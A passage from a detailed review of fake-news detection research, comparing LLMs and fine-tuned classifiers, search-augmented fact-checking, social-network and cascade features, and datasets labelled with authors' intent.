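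Two other comparisons from 2026 are less one-sided. *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* found that several fine-tuned transformers and LLMs got similar results on tweets about the pandemic, and suggests that the small, balanced dataset may be the reason. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* has labels for intent instead of truth alone. The best LLM narrowly beat the best fine-tuned model on three of five yes-or-no questions, each about a single intent. On naming all of an article's intents, the fine-tuned models were well ahead, with a weighted F1 of 0.82 against 0.57 for the best LLM, Llama 3.3 70B.

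Small models also cost less to run, which matters to a platform that has to score every article it carries. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is about 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps at least 95% of BERT's performance on general language tests, according to *WISE* (2025).

### Giving the model a search tool

An LLM with access to a search engine can pick out an article's main claims, search for each, compare the results with the article and combine its findings into a verdict, instead of relying on the article's wording or its own memory. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, FactAgent, in which an LLM follows a workflow modelled on that of human experts and needs no labelled articles. The paper reports that the design of the workflow made a critical difference.

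The clearest evidence of what outside information adds comes from a test called LiveFact. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, in roughly equal numbers of real, fake and ambiguous ones. Human reviewers checked the claims. The team did the searching in advance and gave each model what was available three days before the event, on the day of the headline or three days later. The first three columns show how often models chose the correct final label:

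| Model | Three days before | Headline date | Three days after | F1 for recognising what the early evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 80% | 82% | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 80% | 82% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 79% | 81% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 76% | 77% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 72% | 74% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45% | 69% | 70% | 0.34 |

The last column uses different labels. If the early evidence can't settle a claim, the correct answer is "ambiguous", even if the claim later turns out to be true. This applied to 84% of the claims, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would be 84% accurate. F1 is therefore the fairer measure. GPT-5.2 came first on this task, although it was behind three other models when the later evidence was available. Recognizing that the evidence is insufficient may be the more useful ability for a newsroom, because a wrong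 verdict in the first hours can do more harm than no verdict.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest OpenAI model in these comparisons, so more recent models may well do better. The ranking of the top four models is also uncertain because their overall averages are within one percentage point of each other.

gpt-oss-120b is near the top of this table and at the bottom of the previous one. The claims and labels differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason for the change is that the model checks everything and, when it has no evidence to check against, may treat claims it can't confirm as false.

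Most of the improvement came by the headline date, which seems promising for early detection of widely covered stories. Xu and colleagues took their events from the "World" section of Google News, where many outlets cover the same story at once. For an invented scandal about a local politician, a search might find only copies of the false story. The evidence in LiveFact is also thin because, for copyright reasons, the dataset keeps only page titles, source names and publication times.

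Like other kinds of fact-checking, searching tests whether claims are false, not whether anyone meant to deceive. In the Millbrook example, a thorough system might find the police statement about the arrest and report that the article left it out. That would help an editor, who would still have to find out whether the writer knew about the statement.

### Knowledge cut-offs and leaked test articles

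Without a search tool, a model can rely only on its training data, which stops at a cut-off date. If a minister resigns unexpectedly after that date, the model may rate an accurate report as implausible and a false report that fits the older facts as plausible. Hu and colleagues say that BERT has the same weakness with news that requires knowledge missing from its pretraining text.

Retraining a large model for every news event would cost too much. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) uses knowledge editing, which changes selected facts in a trained model, to update Llama 3 8B with facts and labelled articles about new events. It pairs the LLM with a smaller model fine-tuned on the same events. Someone still has to label the first articles about each event, up to 20% of them in these experiments.

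LIAR, FakeNewsNet and the fact-checks behind their labels have been on the internet for years, so an LLM may have been trained on both the articles and the answers. That would raise its score without making it better at judging new articles. This makes Hu and colleagues' main result more convincing, because GPT-3.5 did worse than BERT even though it may have had this advantage.

Using recent news is the simplest precaution against testing a model on articles it saw in training. MultiDis and EUDisinfo contain only items published after January 2024, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 were released in 2025, so their training data could include some of them. LiveFact is safer for the models it tests. Its events took place three months after GPT-5.2's training cut-off of August 2025.

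Xu and colleagues also check for memorisation by replacing names in both the claim and the evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump". The correct answer stays the same, so a model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict. They multiply the drop in the model's score by the share of verdicts that change, then by 100. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% and 15% of the verdicts change, the result is 0.08 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.2. A high value suggests memorisation, though odd names could also confuse a model that had never encountered the story.

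### Political skew

An LLM that favours one side in politics might be more likely to label the other side's news as fake, but most research on political bias doesn't measure this. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), for example, classifies the stance that models take in free-text answers to political questions. An existing classifier did poorly on answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, so they trained their own on 1,320 examples. But a model could give left-leaning answers and still judge news evenly, or give balanced answers and judge news with a bias.

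Researchers could test a model directly for political bias by comparing how often it wrongly flags accurate articles from the left and from the right. They could also swap the political parties in an article and see whether the score changes, much as Xu and colleagues swap names.

Fine-tuned classifiers can learn biases from their training corpus. Among the BuzzFeed-Webis articles with factual content, 45% of the right-wing ones count as fake, compared with 27% of the left-wing ones and 1% of the mainstream ones. A classifier trained on them could learn to rate accurate right-wing articles as more likely to be fake than accurate left-wing ones. The difference may partly reflect how accurate those publishers were in the week of 2016 that the corpus covers, but it can't be used to judge a particular article, or other publishers in another year.

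### Articles with pictures

Some detectors also use an article's images. Typically, one network turns the text into a vector, another turns the picture into a vector, and a final layer computes a score from both. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026) cites several examples, including EANN and SNIFFER. EANN's training discourages features that identify a particular event, so that the network learns ones that also apply to other events. Hu and colleagues tested a version of EANN without images, which did no better than ordinary BERT. SNIFFER looks for genuine pictures in a false context, such as a photo of an old flood in a report about a new one. A program can catch this by comparing the picture with the caption, but it can't tell whether someone chose the wrong photo deliberately or by mistake.

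## Classifiers that use publishers, readers and patterns of sharing

People who write fake news want it to pass as real, so the text may contain few signs of deception. Shu and colleagues point out that fake news also varies widely in topic and style, and may cite true evidence in the wrong context to support a false claim. For these reasons, they recommend that detectors also use information about who published an article, who shared it and how it spread, though they warn that such data are incomplete and noisy.

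A deceptive writer can easily reword a sentence but has less control over a website's track record or how strangers respond to a story.

### Publishers

A classifier can use a publisher's record as a starting estimate, then adjust it based on the article's wording. Suppose 40% of a site's past articles were deceptive, so the odds that its next one is deceptive are 2 to 3. If the wording is three times as common in deceptive articles as in honest ones, the odds rise to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. The same wording from an outlet with a record of 1% gives a chance of about 3%. This is a sensible way to combine evidence, but it makes it very hard to catch a reporter who fabricates stories at a reputable outlet, as Jayson Blair did at The New York Times.

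New sites have no track record, and Sharma and colleagues note that lists of fake news sites can never be complete because registering a new domain is cheap and easy. A detector can instead use features of the site, such as its age and name. Some fake news sites use an address that resembles a real outlet's, such as abcnews.com.co. Such an address is unusually good evidence of an intent to deceive, since hardly anyone would imitate ABC News's address by accident, but it doesn't show which of the site's articles are invented.

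Links are another source of evidence. Shu and colleagues describe an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues that passes credibility scores through a network of users, their tweets and the events the tweets describe. The algorithm resembles PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them.

In *Separating Facts from Fiction*, Volkova, Shaffer and colleagues (2017) tested links between Twitter accounts as a signal for classifying about 130,000 posts from the two weeks around the Brussels bombings of March 2016. Half were retweets involving verified news accounts. The other half involved accounts that public lists classed as propaganda, hoaxes, clickbait or satire. Each post got its account's label. The team gave a recurrent network each post's text, the other accounts mentioned in the post, and cues from word lists, such as hedges and subjective words. They removed mentions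 of the account that had determined the label.

| Input | Accuracy, suspicious or verified | Macro F1, four suspicious types |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 78% | 0.63 |
| Text and mentions | 83% | 0.71 |
| Text and word-list cues | 93% | 0.63 |
| All three | 95% | 0.66 |

The mentions helped most in separating the four types, which differ partly in intent. But only eight hoax accounts and nine satire accounts supplied posts, and posts from one account could appear in both the training and test data. The network may therefore have learned which accounts people tend to mention alongside each source. Volkova and colleagues acknowledge that labels should apply to individual tweets, but say labelling each one would have cost too much.

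A link also doesn't imply approval. Some verified accounts in the study were linked to propaganda and clickbait accounts through retweets and mentions, but a newspaper might mention a propaganda outlet to criticise it.

### The people who share an article

The simplest reader features are an account's age, its number of followers and whether the platform has verified it. A program can average these over everyone who shared an article.

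Sharma and colleagues cite a study of Facebook users in which 77% of those who interacted with science pages and 92% of those who interacted with conspiracy posts gave 95% of their likes to only one of the two kinds of content. Tacchini and colleagues built a detector that uses this pattern to predict whether a post is a hoax from who liked it.

Ruchansky, Seo and Liu (2017), in *CSI*, present a network that learns a suspiciousness score for every user. It has three parts, called Capture, Score and Integrate:

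1. Capture divides the sharing of an article into hours. For each hour with any activity, an LSTM receives the number of posts, the time since the last active hour, a summary of the users involved and the text of their posts. It turns the whole sequence into one vector.
2. Score links every two users by the number of articles they have both shared. It compresses these links into 50 numbers per user and computes a score between 0 and 1 from them.
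3. Integrate averages the scores of everyone who shared the article, adds the average to the vector from Capture and computes the probability that the article is fake.

If three people with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 share an article, the average is 0.6. CSI uses the text people write when they share the article, not the text of the article.

The team tested CSI on 992 news stories from Twitter and 4,664 discussion topics from Weibo, a Chinese platform. About half of each set was fake.

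| Input | Accuracy on Twitter | Accuracy on Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the posts | 84.7% | 92.8% |
| Text and timing | 85.4% | 93.9% |
| Text, timing and users | 89.2% | 95.3% |

Information about users added 3.8 percentage points on Twitter and 1.4 on Weibo, and timing added only about one. The users with the highest scores were among the first to share fake stories, but shared real ones no earlier than other people. Ruchansky and colleagues see this as a sign of groups that promote fake news, but it could also come from people who sincerely follow the same fringe websites.

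The Twitter data contain only about 2.5 posts per user, so many of the scores are based on very little evidence. CSI also assumes that one fixed score can describe a person. According to *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021), a later detector called FNED drops this assumption and is designed to detect fake news earlier.

### Comments

Readers sometimes explain what is wrong with a story. *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes an article claiming that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians as part of a nuclear deal. One reader replied that a president has no power to do this and it would take an act of Congress.

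Their program, dEFEND, looks for comments like this one. Recurrent networks turn each sentence of the article and each comment into a vector. The program then computes a table of numbers that measure how strongly each comment relates to each sentence:

F = tanh(CᵀWS)

S contains the sentence vectors, C contains the comment vectors, and W contains weights learned in training. The program uses F to assign an attention weight to each sentence and comment. It then computes a weighted average of the sentence vectors and another of the comment vectors, and calculates a score from the two averages. The comments with the highest attention weights also serve as an explanation for the user.

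In the Iranian example, the comment about Congress got a weight of 0.0160, the highest of the four shown. An irrelevant fragment, "Walkaway from their", still got 0.0080. When crowd workers compared dEFEND's top five comments with those of another network, HPA-BLSTM, most preferred dEFEND's for 32 of 50 fake articles.

The team tested dEFEND on FakeNewsNet articles with at least three comments:

| Method | Input | Accuracy, politics | Accuracy, celebrities |
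|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | None | 65% | 62% |
| HAN | Article | 84% | 74% |
| HPA-BLSTM | Comments | 85% | 75% |
| CSI without its user features | Article and comments | 83% | 77% |
| dEFEND | Article and comments | 90% | 81% |

dEFEND did about as well with comments alone as with the article alone, and better with both. However, some comments may repeat a fact-checker's verdict, because people do reply to false stories with links to fact-checks, and the paper mentions no time limit on the comments it used. If a reader has posted PolitiFact's verdict under a story, a program can match PolitiFact's label without judging the story.

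### Turning a cascade into a graph

When someone posts an article and others share it, the chain of shares is called a cascade. A program can represent a cascade as a graph in which each person is a node and each share is an edge between two nodes.

Suppose Ana posts an article, Ben, Cara and Dev retweet it from Ana, and Eve retweets it from Ben:

- The **size** is 5, the number of people involved.
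- The **depth** is 2, the number of steps from Ana to Eve.
- The **maximum breadth** is 3, the largest number of people at any one depth.
- The **structural virality** is 1.8, the average number of steps between two people in the graph. If everyone had retweeted Ana directly, it would be 1.6, and in a single chain of five people it would be 2.

Researchers often have to infer who got the article from whom. In one method that Shu and colleagues describe, an edge joins two users if one follows the other and posted the article later. If Eve follows both Ben and Cara, and both posted the article before she did, this rule can't show which of them she got it from.

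A graph neural network passes information along the edges. Each person starts with some features, and in every round the network combines each person's values with those of their neighbours. In a simplified version, the only feature is the share of a person's past posts that linked to fake stories, and each round replaces it with the average for that person and their neighbours:

| Person | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
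|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dev | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Eve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.465 |

Eve's history affects Ben's value in the first round and, through Ben, Ana's value in the second. The final average depends on the shape of the graph. If Eve had retweeted Ana instead of Ben, it would be 0.42, even with the same five people and histories. Real networks use hundreds of features per person, multiply them by learned weights in each round, and feed the result into a final layer that computes a score.

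### Do false stories spread differently?

Detectors can use the shape of a cascade only if true and false stories spread differently. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) reported such a difference in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about three million people spread stories that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated.

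False stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Larger followings don't explain the difference, because people who spread false stories had fewer followers and newer accounts. After accounting for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. They suspect that novelty is part of the reason, since false stories differed more from what users had recently seen and drew more surprised replies.

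Fact-checkers choose unusual stories, so the team also had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly the same. But an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, by Friggeri and colleagues, found that true rumours got more shares on average than false ones and that their cascades differed little in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common.

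Larger cascades also tend to be deeper and broader because more people can pass the story on. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the Twitter data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and found that the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. According to Stanford University (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, it was impossible to tell them apart by how they spread.

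Juul and Ugander found that cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in structure after controlling for size, so the method can detect such differences where they exist. For true and false news, the main difference seems to be how likely each person is to pass a story on. A detector could still use cascade size, but size isn't very informative until an article has spread.

### Graph networks on FakeNewsNet

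Some papers nevertheless report that graph networks exceed 97% accuracy on FakeNewsNet's celebrity articles. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) investigated whether the graphs account for this accuracy. It compared five graph networks with a simple network that averages the features of everyone in a cascade and ignores the connections. For the worked cascade, the simple network would get 0.48 no matter whom Eve had retweeted.

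| Network | Accuracy, celebrities | Accuracy, politics |
|---|---|---|
| GCNFN | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% | 76.3% |
| GAT | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| GCN | 91.2% | 70.5% |
| GNNCL | 91.2% | 80.7% |
| No graph | 90.8% | 74.3% |

Four of the five graph networks beat the simple one by less than a percentage point on the celebrity articles. The exception, GCNFN, also feeds text features directly into its last layers, so its lead may not come from the graph. The political results are harder to interpret because there are only 314 cascades and the margins of error are wide. The paper's body text lists scores of 93.9% and 80.9% for the simple network, higher than those in its table, which would make the graphs look even less useful.

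In a more convincing second experiment, Karn and Jensen rewired the edges at random, and accuracy on the celebrity articles stayed above 90%. When they instead shuffled the features among cascades, the accuracy of GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance. GCN and GNNCL still reached about 80%, perhaps because they could use the size or density of the graphs.

The graphs in FakeNewsNet contain little structure to learn from. More than three-quarters of the nodes are one step from the original article, so most cascades look like a star. Graph networks clearly beat the simple network on artificial data where the graphs of the two classes had different shapes and the features were pure noise. The simple network did no better than guessing on that data. Graph networks can therefore learn from structure, but high scores on FakeNewsNet are poor evidence that they have done so.

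These experiments also don't test detectors on new events or new users. Karn and Jensen divided the cascades at random, as the developers of CSI and dEFEND had done with their articles. Stories about the same event, shared by the same people, could therefore appear in both training and test data. A harder test would exclude every story about certain events, or every post by certain users, from the training data. CSI might lose much of its advantage on new users, because it would have no data on their past behavior.

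### Late evidence and missing data

A detector that relies on readers' reactions can't judge an article until people have reacted to it. In CSI's Twitter data, people kept posting about an article for 1,983 hours on average, or nearly 12 weeks, and the published accuracies use this whole record. The median fact-check in Wack and colleagues' study came out after four days. CSI might work with less data, but its reported results don't show that it can reach a verdict before human fact-checkers do. Suhang Wang, one of dEFEND's developers, told Penn State that the aim should be to detect fake news within a few hours, because once it spreads "the damage has already been done".

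Some researchers try to avoid the wait by simulating readers. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) uses software agents to create a virtual cascade for an article before a real one exists. This could help a classifier make better use of the text, but simulated readers can't add knowledge that a real reader might have from, for example, watching the interview that an article misquotes.

Data is also harder to get now than when researchers built these systems. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts on Facebook, in 2024. Researchers can request Vosoughi and colleagues' full data, but the standard agreement lets them use it only to validate the original results. Building a new detector with it would require a separate agreement with the platform.

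Even a platform's own data have gaps. If Ben deletes his account in the worked example, Eve's only link to the rest of the cascade disappears. *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026) describes how such faults can combine when a graph network passes irrelevant or misleading comments along wrong edges, adding to the noise elsewhere in the graph.

### Sincere sharers

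Readers' behaviour is at best indirect evidence of an author's intent. Zhou and Zafarani distinguish malicious users, who spread fake news deliberately, from ordinary users, who spread it without realising it is false. Ordinary users may share a story because it confirms their beliefs, they have seen it many times or their friends are sharing it. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories still spread farther than true ones after they removed automated accounts from the data, but they make no claims about intent.

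Suppose a local charity publishes an honest but mistaken warning about a vaccine, and it becomes popular with people who often share invented health stories. CSI would probably give the warning a high score because of its readers. An accurate article about a vaccine recall could also get a higher score if those people shared it.

Zhou and Zafarani suggest that patterns of spread can still help reveal intent, because malicious users should play a part in promoting deceptive news. Automated accounts are one possible sign of such promotion. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that automated accounts spreading fake news were much more active than those spreading other news, although similar proportions of the users spreading each kind of news posted through automated software. But a promoter may have no connection with the author. Proof that a publisher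 secretly ran the accounts promoting its stories would be much stronger evidence of intent to deceive, but neither CSI nor dEFEND checks for such a connection.

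## Models trained to identify the author's intent

Some researchers take the word "intentionally" in the definition of fake news literally and train models to identify what an author was trying to achieve. To train and test these models, they need articles labeled with the author's actual intent, which is hard to determine when nobody can question the author.

### Five kinds of malicious intent

*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) presents MALINT, a corpus of 1,600 news articles from about 50 mainstream and alternative sources. An annotator and a supervisor independently marked each article as credible, disinformation or hard to say. They marked 584 articles as disinformation, and for these they also chose any number of five malicious intents:

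- undermining the credibility of public institutions
- undermining international organisations and alliances, for instance by portraying NATO as an aggressor
- promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms
- changing political views
- promoting anti-scientific views

In the first round, the two readers agreed on 85% of the credibility labels and 65% of the intent labels. If both called about 36.5% of the articles disinformation, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.68, almost the same as Golbeck and colleagues reported. The supervisor then settled the disagreements, consulting a senior fact-checker if necessary. Final agreement between supervisors was above 95%, but people who reach agreement by discussing an article can still be wrong about the author's intent.

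The annotation guidelines state that an author's intention "can only be presumed" in most cases, so the team counted all false or manipulative content as disinformation, including falsehoods that people spread by mistake. A reporter who misread a vaccine study in good faith could get the label "promoting anti-scientific views".

Credible articles in MALINT have no intent labels, because its team considers them inherently free of malicious intent. To measure intent separately from falsity, researchers would need false articles labelled as honest mistakes and true articles labelled as manipulative, and MALINT has neither. About 36% of its articles have at least one intent label and 36.5% are disinformation, and nearly all the disinformation articles have an intent label. Predicting whether a MALINT article has any malicious intent is therefore almost the same as predicting whether it is disinformation.

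The MALINT team mentions a Vietnamese corpus, RMDM, that has separate labels for unintentional errors and deliberate harm. Its annotators presumably had the same trouble telling the two apart.

### How well models predict the labels

The team fine-tuned seven small models, including versions of BERT, and gave five large language models the same task without training them. The table shows F1 scores for yes-or-no questions, each about a single intent. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the score of a hypothetical program that recognises disinformation perfectly but cannot tell intents apart, so it answers "yes" for every disinformation article.

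| Intent | Articles | Best small model | Best LLM | Word counts | Flagging all disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | 321 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Undermining international organisations | 234 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Promoting antagonisms | 222 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

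For two of the five intents, the imaginary program does at least as well as the best real model, which shows how high a program can score without any information about intent. It isn't a practical alternative, because no real program recognises disinformation perfectly.

The models did clearly better than this on anti-scientific views, so they can distinguish some of the categories, but they may do it by topic. An article that attacks science will usually mention vaccines, climate or medicine, and a logistic regression on word counts already reaches 0.60. The paper also defines malicious intent as a generalisation of a narrative that recurs in several disinformation articles, so the intent assigned to an article depends partly on its subject matter.

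RoBERTa Base had a weighted F1 of 0.82 for naming all of an article's intents at once, but it never scored above 0.69 on a single intent. A weighted average can't be higher than the best score in it, so the model must have done far better when it learned the five intents together, or the two evaluations differed in some other way. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The small models read only the first 256 tokens of each article, roughly a fifth of the average length, so whatever they recognised was near the top.

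### Analysing intent before giving a verdict

The same team tested whether thinking about intent helps an LLM recognise disinformation. Their method takes its name, intent-based inoculation, from a theory in psychology that people resist persuasion better if someone warns them and gives them counter-arguments beforehand. It has two steps:

1. The model reads the article and a description of the five intents. It answers "yes" or "no" for each intent and explains why.
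2. The model gets the article again, together with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent. It then decides whether the article is disinformation.

The team compared this method with three ordinary prompts, using five LLMs and five English datasets. Average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778, or about six points. The gain was seven points on articles and three on social media posts. On MALINT itself, it was about four points.

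F1 also rose from 0.789 to 0.849 on texts published after the models' training data ended, so the improvement doesn't depend on the models having seen the texts in training. In six other languages, the average gain was 20%. The texts in those languages came from a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation, so they match the list of intents well, which includes turning people against NATO and the EU.

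It is less clear that the analysis of intent caused the improvement, because the warning may have caused much of it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, tested a stronger warning on its own, telling models that a news item was likely to contain intentional distortions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71% to 88% on misleading items but fell from 82% to 61% on honest ones. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, accuracy on honest items fell from 96% to 3%.

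F1 can rise even when a model wrongly flags more honest items as misleading. With equal numbers of misleading and honest items, the warning would raise GPT-4o's F1 from 0.75 to 0.77 but lower its overall accuracy from 77% to 74%. The MALINT experiments compare the whole method with ordinary prompts, so they can't separate the effect of the analysis from that of the warning.

If analyzing intent helps, a model's verdicts should be better when it identifies the intent correctly. The team checked this for each pairing of five models and five intents. In 14 of the 25 pairs, average F1 was higher when the model had identified the intent correctly; it was lower in 10 and the same in one. This is weak evidence either way, because the articles whose intent a model misidentified may include a different share of disinformation, and that alone changes F1.

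### News written from a stated intent

Wu and colleagues generated the news themselves to avoid guessing at authors' intentions. They argue that annotators of real articles can only infer intent afterwards, as readers. Their corpus, DeceptionDecoded, starts with 2,000 genuine news items, each with a picture, a caption and a reference article.

GPT-4o acted as a news creator. For each item, it first wrote an intent, which consisted of the areas of society the creator wanted to influence, such as public health, and a plan for influencing them. It then rewrote the caption or described a new picture for an image generator to produce. Each item got six new versions, three with a changed caption and three with a changed picture, for a total of 12,000 versions. In each set of three, one version was subtly misleading, one significantly misleading and one faithful to the original.

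One original caption describes people laying flowers near the Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crash site in Ukraine. With the same picture, the subtly distorted caption describes them as "seemingly indifferent" to the crash site, and the significantly distorted one describes them as celebrating.

The team gave 14 models the picture, caption and reference article, and asked whether the item was misleading. The table shows how often six of them were right:

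| Model | Caption: subtle | Caption: significant | Caption: faithful | Picture: subtle | Picture: significant | Picture: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 72% | 94% | 89% | 46% | 67% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 93% | 92% | 53% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 93% | 87% | 52% | 69% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 71% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50% | 83% | 94% | 29% | 42% | 89% |
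| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 46% | 96% | 21% | 36% | 95% |

The better models detected more than 90% of the significant caption changes but only about 70% of the subtle ones. Changed pictures were harder to detect. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In a separate test, the team removed the reference article, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% to 22% on subtle caption changes and from 93% to 52% on significant ones. Removing the picture instead lowered accuracy by only about seven and five points, respectively. Without a reliable account of the crash site, for example, a caption about indifferent locals seems plausible.

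Three graduate students compared a sample of 240 altered items side by side with the originals and judged whether the changes could mislead an average reader. Their majority verdict matched the intended label for 99% of the changed captions and 89% of the changed pictures. They disagreed about 36 items, nearly all subtle distortions. In one, a caption about wolves in Yellowstone had become a warning about a dangerous pack near popular hiking trails. One student found this misleading, while another thought it a fair inference because the park has many trails.

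This check tested whether the items were misleading, not whether anyone could tell why they had been written. The students were also given the creator's stated aims and plan, and judged that 86% to 94% of the distortions fitted them. But checking a caption against a known motive is much easier than working out an unknown one.

DeceptionDecoded records an intent for every item, much as corpora of commissioned fakes do, but it doesn't separate intent from distortion either, because every misleading version comes from a creator told to mislead and every faithful version from one told to be accurate. A careless caption writer could also describe mourners as indifferent, and a model that compares captions with reference articles would flag that caption as well as a deliberately misleading one.

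Training on DeceptionDecoded seems useful for detecting false news. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of its items raised the model's macro F1 on FakeNewsNet from 0.45 to 0.69. Some of this gain may come from the model flagging items more often rather than telling them apart better, because before fine-tuning it labelled every item in DeceptionDecoded honest.

### Feeding inferred intent into a detector

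Two other methods use intent as an extra feature for predicting whether an article is fake. *Why Misinformation is Created?* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents DM-INTER, which asks a language model up to nine yes-or-no questions about an article. The first three are general, such as whether the article is aimed at the public. If that answer is yes, the next questions are whether the article is meant to spread knowledge and whether it is meant to attract attention. The program turns the questions and answers into a vector, and an attention layer combines this with the vectors for the article's words.

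The corpora contain no correct answers to these questions, so DM-INTER learns to answer them without labelled examples. It assumes that some intents, such as spreading knowledge, go with true articles and that others, such as bias, go with fake ones. If the answers for a training article contradict its label, the article gets less weight in training. This is circular, since the program uses the true-or-fake label to check its answers about intent. The circularity accounts for little of the result, though, because removing the weighting lowered macro F1 by only about 0.2 points.

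DM-INTER raised macro F1 by an average of 1.0 points on GossipCop, 1.7 on PolitiFact and 1.8 on Snopes, compared with the same detectors without intent. The form of the questions mattered, since asking only "what is the intent behind this article?" gave a slightly lower score on GossipCop than asking nothing about intent.

Wang and colleagues give only three examples to support their claim that DM-INTER's answers are accurate, and the examples are not very convincing. In one, DM-INTER classifies an article about the film *Ocean's 8* as attention-seeking. The team attributes this to exaggerated words such as "Warning", but the article was warning readers about spoilers. In another, the program detects no intent in an article but correctly labels it fake. Those two answers contradict each other if fake news has to be intentional.

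*Bridging Thoughts and Words* describes a detector called InSide. An LLM writes freely about the author's beliefs, desires and plan, and the expected outcome, instead of choosing the intent from a fixed list. The program then builds two graphs. One links each sentence to its neighbours and to the people, places and organisations it mentions. The other links the four aspects of intent to each other and to finer details that the program learns by relating them to the sentences. A set of extra nodes passes information between the two graphs, and the program computes the final score from the average of these nodes.

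The idea is that wording changes faster than motives. The paper gives the example of two advertisements disguised as health news. One is full of exclamation marks and the other cites scientific findings, but both are meant to sell health products.

These are macro F1 scores on three corpora, with the test articles newer than the training articles:

| Method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
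| BERT, text only | 0.604 | 0.788 | 0.755 |
| GenFEND, text and invented reader comments | 0.638 | 0.837 | 0.787 |
| DM-INTER | 0.618 | 0.796 | 0.776 |
| LLM's verdict | 0.413 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| LLM's verdict after analysing intent | 0.439 | 0.683 | Omitted |
| InSide | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.806 |

The omitted score, 0.539, comes from a row in which three of the five figures match the PolitiFact ones to four decimal places, so someone probably copied them by mistake. If the score were correct, it would mean that analysing intent made the LLM much worse at judging Chinese news.

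InSide beat BERT by five to eight points, and the best method that doesn't use intent by two to four. Not all of this gain comes from intent. Removing the people, places and organisations from the first graph lowered the score on PolitiFact by about two points, the same as removing the finer details of intent. Hu and colleagues also improved on BERT by using an LLM's comments on wording and plausibility, so an LLM's notes may help a small classifier whatever they are about. A fairer test of intent would compare InSide with a version given notes of the same length on another subject.

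Both methods learn from labels for truth, so they keep whichever descriptions of intent help predict falsity. InSide isn't meant for honest errors, according to its developers, but it can't learn to exclude them because its training labels don't distinguish them from lies.

### People who share fake news by mistake

Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *This is Fake! Shared it by Mistake*, studied the intent of people who spread fake news instead of the people who write it. They used psychological explanations of why someone might unknowingly share a false story to build an "influence graph" and estimate whether each person spread a story deliberately. They report that the estimates separate intentional from unintentional spreaders, and that adding them to existing detectors significantly improves fake news detection.

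The MALINT paper reports a slight improvement, which could still be statistically significant. It also says that an algorithm labelled the data and that most people who spread fake news did so unintentionally. If an algorithm supplied the labels, agreement with them shows that the estimates follow the same assumptions, not that they match what people were thinking.

The finding about unintentional spreaders fits the Pew survey, in which more people reported sharing fake news than reported sharing it knowingly. It is also a reason to treat a person's history of sharing false stories as weaker evidence of bad faith.

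### Whether one article can reveal its author's intent

An author's purpose affects what they put in an article. A reader can often tell that a health story was written to sell pills, and a program can learn to do the same. This is the best argument for trying to infer intent from text, and the MALINT results suggest that inferring intent this way partly works.

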